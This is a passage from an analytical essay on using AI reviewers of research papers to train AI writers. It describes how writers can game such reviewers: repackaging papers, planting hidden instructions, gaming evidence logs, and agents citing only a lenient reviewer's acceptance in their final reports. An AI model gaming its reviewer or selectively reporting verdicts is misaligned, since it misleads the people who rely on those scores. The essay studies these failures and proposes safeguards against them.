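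*ProReviewer* instead requires the reviewer to keep a log of evidence. As it reads, the reviewer records claims, open questions and notes, and marks each claim as supported, weak, invalid or still to be checked. Every strength and weakness in the review must cite entries in the log. Two people audited 120 of these strengths and weaknesses from 30 papers. The cited entries supported 98.3% of them, and 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper. Many of the unfaithful entries came from reading the wrong row or column of a table.

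That makes the reviews much easier to audit, but the audit covers only what the reviewer wrote down. ProReviewer still missed nearly three quarters of the reasoning errors planted in papers. Writers may also be able to game the log, though nobody has tested this. If the reviewer counts a claim in the introduction as supported once it finds corroboration in a later section, a writer can add a sentence there that merely sounds like corroboration.

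*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer with a search tool for preprints, trained to cite only papers it had retrieved. A program compares every reference with the search log and penalizes the whole review if any is missing from it. This seems to have worked, since the score for avoiding invented references rose from −0.82 before training to 0.86 after.

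It is less clear whether the reviews improved. People preferred InternReviewer's reviews to human-written ones 85% of the time, but they also preferred the untrained model's reviews to human-written ones 80% of the time, and GPT-5.2's 90% of the time. Preference is also a poor test of whether a review judges the paper correctly. Much of the remaining reward comes from resembling human reviews, which are noisy.

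Su and colleagues suggest using the reviewer inside a research agent as a fast quality signal, "closing the loop" between experiments, writing and assessment. But none of the three teams included a writer that revises or trains to satisfy the new reviewer in their main experiments. Those results cover only papers that nobody had optimized for the reviewers, and older reviewers also looked fairly good on such papers.

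Yang and colleagues propose that a reviewing model should have to resist revisions that change only a paper's presentation before anyone automates review with it. They released their attack and dataset as a benchmark, so this missing test would not be hard to run. They add that passing it would not be enough to make deployment safe. Baumann and colleagues likewise ask conferences to test a reviewing system by attacking it with both rewritten papers and hidden instructions before its output influences any decision.

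### Making the gaps harder to exploit

A writer can respond to a reviewer without exploiting it. Vats and colleagues have the strongest evidence for the optimistic view, because their agent could run experiments and fixed most of the weaknesses in execution. It was told to leave a paper's central contribution alone and to record a concern as unresolved if addressing it would change that contribution. Giving a writer the means to fix a problem, and letting it report when it can't, probably removes much of the incentive to disguise the problem. Some incentive remains because rewording still takes less work than running an experiment.

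**Limits on queries.** The simplest restriction is to let the writer see fewer reviews. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, rewriting once after one review gained only a fifth to a quarter as much as repeated repackaging. The two methods also differed in other ways, so the number of reviews doesn't explain the whole gap.

However, limiting how many times each paper can be scored does little when the scores are used for training. CycleResearcher's writer learned from more than 12,000 papers in a single round, and although each paper was scored only once, the writer could still learn which papers the reviewer scores highly. A useful limit would have to cover the total number of scores that influence a writer. Builders have little reason to accept such a limit, since they use automated reviewers to get more scores.

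**Limits on selection.** A builder can also avoid always taking the top-scoring paper. In the earlier example, where one draft in 1,000 is flawed but gets the top score, keeping the best of 1,000 drafts yields an expected quality gain of 0.60 standard deviations. Picking at random from the top 100 yields about 0.87, because the chance of picking a flawed draft drops to about 1%, even though the average paper in that group is weaker than the best honest one. If there were no flawed drafts, picking at random would reduce the expected gain by nearly half, from 1.62 to 0.88.

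One safeguard is a second reviewer whose scores the writer never sees. It can reveal when revisions raise the guiding reviewer's scores without improving the paper. Vats and colleagues used Stanford Reviewer this way, and it also preferred the later versions. On 650 ICLR papers, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.57 for the guiding reviewer, so it is slightly less reliable but still a reasonable second opinion.

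AI reviewers share errors. Yang and colleagues' repackaged papers kept about 60% of their gain when other models reviewed them, so a withheld AI reviewer would have shown most of an improvement that came from rewriting alone. A gap between the two reviewers, like the one that appeared when Goel and colleagues trained a model to write research plans, is therefore good evidence of a problem, but agreement between them is weak evidence that there is none.

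A withheld reviewer also becomes a weaker safeguard the more builders use it. Each time they consult it to decide when to stop training or which version to keep, they partly select for what that reviewer scores highly. After enough of these decisions, the system has been optimized for the withheld reviewer too.

**Joint updating.** Weng and colleagues wanted to update CycleReviewer along with the writer but didn't say where the new information would come from. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gets it from human decisions to accept or reject papers. The system rewrites the code of its own agents and divides the search into periods. Within a period, one frozen reviewer scores all the writers, while candidate replacements review a separate set of papers with known human decisions. A candidate takes over only if it does better on those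 papers. The system then discards every score that depended on the old reviewer, because the two reviewers' scores aren't comparable.

To avoid promoting a reviewer that was merely lucky, the system compares cautious estimates of accuracy. If a reviewer has got $S$ decisions right and $F$ wrong, its estimate is the 5th percentile of the distribution

$$\text{Beta}(1+S,\ 1+F)$$

which describes how accurate it could plausibly be. A reviewer that is right on 8 of 10 papers gets 0.53, and one that is right on 75 of 100 gets 0.67. The second would win despite its lower raw accuracy.

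The system also tests candidate reviewers on the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted. It treats those acceptances as mistakes and gives candidates credit for rejecting the papers. The resulting reviewer was equally strict with AI-written and human-written papers. A panel of AI judges accepted 40.5% of papers by writers developed with this system, compared with 21.8% of papers by writers developed against a frozen reviewer based on the one in The AI Scientist.

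This is the most carefully designed safeguard of its kind, and the human decisions matter more than the updating because they keep the writer and reviewer from drifting away from human judgment together. But those decisions concern conference submissions, so they may be of little use for judging the unusual papers that an optimizing writer produces. Training a reviewer to reject every AI-written paper that the old reviewer accepted could also teach it to penalize AI-style prose, or to reject the best papers along with the worst. The rise to 40.5% was again measured by AI judges. Human ratings of even a few dozen papers from each group would be much better evidence of whether the science improved.

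**Blocking rules.** Some reviewers in the BadScientist experiment accepted papers despite voicing suspicions about them. A rule that blocks acceptance whenever a reviewer raises a serious concern would prevent those acceptances. It can't help when the reviewer notices nothing, and asking reviewers to look harder for fabrication produced many false alarms about real papers. More than half of PaperCritic's concerns fail its own standard, even though the team trained it to avoid bad ones, so a rule that treats every concern as fatal would probably block a lot of sound work.

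Penalizing a paper whenever the reviewer raises a concern would teach the writer to avoid whatever triggers concerns, perhaps by deleting a suspicious table. It would be more sensible to suspend the paper until evidence from outside the manuscript, such as a rerun of the experiment, settled the question.

### Checks that do not depend on prose

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems like The AI Scientist, notes that these systems usually check their own work, often with a model from the same family as the one that wrote the paper, so the check relies on the same capability it is meant to test. Code and formal proofs can avoid this problem because a confident abstract doesn't affect whether a program runs or a proof is valid.

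Mathematics has the strictest form of automated checking. Lean is a programming language in which a person or model can write a proof so that a computer checks every step. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by one of its models, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, explains what that code does and doesn't guarantee.

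Lean checks that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. It doesn't check that the formal statement is the one in the paper. Suppose someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as

$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \implies a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still accept the statement as well-formed, but it will never accept a proof of it. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more worrying, because it can have a valid proof.

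Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered every headline result, so this isn't deception. But a loop that rewarded papers for including Lean code that compiles would reward these papers as much as the others. The three papers that OpenAI has retracted, all because of a sign error, had no Lean code. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because more than half of all the papers had none.

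A mathematician who knows Lean can usually check easily that a formal statement matches the one in the paper, but this is harder when the standard library lacks the definitions. In a recent machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of definitions affect what the theorem means, and according to Xena, there is no known claim that anyone has checked all the crucial ones by hand. Even so, a person has to read only the statement and its definitions because the computer checks the proof, whereas a paper in ordinary prose allows no comparable division of labour.

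Most machine learning papers rest their claims on experiments rather than theorems, so the nearest equivalent to checking a proof is rerunning the code on fresh data. That would have exposed the invented results that CycleResearcher's reviewer scored generously. Access to an agent's records has also helped auditors find hidden failures. But rerunning the code doesn't show that the experiment was worth running or that it answers the paper's question.

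In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, for example, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate computing budget. Researchers who wrote the original submissions then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

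Both rejected the work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had studied personality in language models using traits that appeared hand-picked. The other had tried a few signals for detecting changes in data and, when these failed, concluded that no signal would work, which the author called a "proof by example" fallacy. Rerunning the experiments would not have caught either problem. The agents had provided code to reproduce every result, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments.

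That last finding is evidence against a crude version of the argument, in which agents game their reviewers whenever they can. These agents started with more marketable claims and gave them up when the evidence contradicted them. When AI reviewers complained, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, even though caveats tend to lower AI scores. But the agents received reviews only as advice and weren't trained on the scores, so the result doesn't show how an agent trained on reviewer scores would behave.

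The study is limited because it covers only two papers, and its graders knew that an AI had written them and had their own views on how to answer the questions. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Still, people who have spent months on a question are much harder to impress with presentation than a reviewer who is new to it. There are, however, far too few such people to check more than a small sample of what agents produce.

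A builder with several checks can also undermine them by choosing which verdicts to cite. The agents in this study consulted their own reviewer, which never recommended acceptance, and three outside tools. The most lenient was Stanford Agentic Reviewer, apparently the same tool that Vats and colleagues used as their withheld reviewer. It recommended acceptance for early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports, which put a misleadingly good verdict on record without anyone needing to fool a reviewer.

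### Training on reviews that AI wrote

The last premise is the least tested. Under this premise, papers and reviews from the loop become training data, so their errors reappear in later AI writers and reviewers.

InternReviewer's dataset includes ICLR reviews up to 2025, which Su and colleagues treat as the gold standard of human judgement. But reviewers wrote some of them with AI. ProReviewer's training papers also come from ICLR 2025. A model that learns to imitate such reviews is partly learning from other models, and it also learns any tendency they have to overrate weak papers.

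What this does over time is conjecture, but a simple model gives a sense of scale. Let $b_t$ be the bias of the reviewer in generation $t$, say the number of points it adds for confident prose. Suppose that a share $a$ of the next reviewer's training data comes from the current reviewer, that the rest is unbiased, and that each round of training adds a new bias $\delta$. Then

$$b_{t+1} = a\,b_t + \delta$$

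and the bias settles at $\delta/(1-a)$. If each round adds 0.1 points, a share of 21%, the figure for fully AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026, leads to a bias of 0.13 points, a share of 50% to 0.2, and a share of 90% to a full point. Only when all of the data comes from the loop does the bias grow without limit.

On these assumptions, a moderate amount of AI text does modest harm, which is the best reply to the premise. But the model also assumes that human reviewers don't pick up habits from the AI reviews they read, and that writers don't change in response. If these assumptions are wrong, the supposedly unbiased data drifts too.

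The closest available measurement covers only one turn of the loop. After Baumann and colleagues had AI rewrite papers, the average similarity between AI reviews of the same paper rose only slightly, from 0.882 to 0.891. Nobody knows whether further turns would add to this increase.

AI-written reviews can also be useful training data if someone checks them. Ryu and colleagues included them to cover problems that human reviewers might have missed, and they make up 37.6% of the dataset's review points. The human points come from ICLR 2020 to 2023, so nearly all of them predate ChatGPT. The team then had every point labelled for quality, including the human ones. A language model did the labelling, which is a weakness, although its labels agreed with those of three experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

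Builders can record where each review came from and keep a set of older human reviews that no later model has touched. They can also refuse to promote a new reviewer unless it improves on decisions made by people, as Iacob and colleagues do. Both precautions become harder as AI-assisted reviewing spreads, because recent judgements are difficult to certify as human. Old reviews, meanwhile, don't cover new methods.

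### Human review and better models

People who favour automation can point out that human review has many of the same flaws. Committees disagree about which papers to accept, authors gain from bold framing, and some reviewers have formed rings to accept one another's work. Baumann and colleagues reply that human errors are spread across many people and partly cancel out, while AI models' errors are correlated, so a rewrite that gets a paper a better review from one copy of a model will do the same with every copy.

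The claim that a trick that works on one human reviewer won't work on others is too strong. Human reviewers also have shared tastes, which authors learn to write for. But authors learn them over years and a handful of submissions, while a research agent can learn a model's preferences in an afternoon. This difference in speed seems a better reason to hold AI reviewers to a higher standard than any claim that people are less biased.

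Better models may also close some of the gaps. Recent ones find many more planted errors than older ones and are less easily swayed by hidden instructions. Baumann and colleagues reply that future progress doesn't justify deploying systems that fail now, and that even with a capable AI reviewer, it would be unclear who is accountable for a bad decision. In a survey they cite, 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers opposed official AI reviews. These are good points about conferences, but they matter less to a company running a research agent on its own computers, which doesn't need anyone's consent and mainly wants to know if the loop will work.

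When an AI reviewer is used to train an AI writer, progress in reviewing matters only relative to progress in writing, because the same models do both. If good research is easier to recognize than to produce, the reviewer could stay ahead of the writer. Kirgis and colleagues found a hint of this. The AI reviews identified many of the flaws that the experts later found, but the agents couldn't fix them. They note that a reviewer that could reliably judge research might drive quick progress through reinforcement learning.

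This is the strongest argument for building the loop, but so far the evidence for it comes from AI reviews of two bad papers. A reviewer that rejects everything would have agreed with the experts just as often. An easy way to test whether the AI reviewers could recognize better work would have been to give them the original authors' own papers without saying who wrote them.
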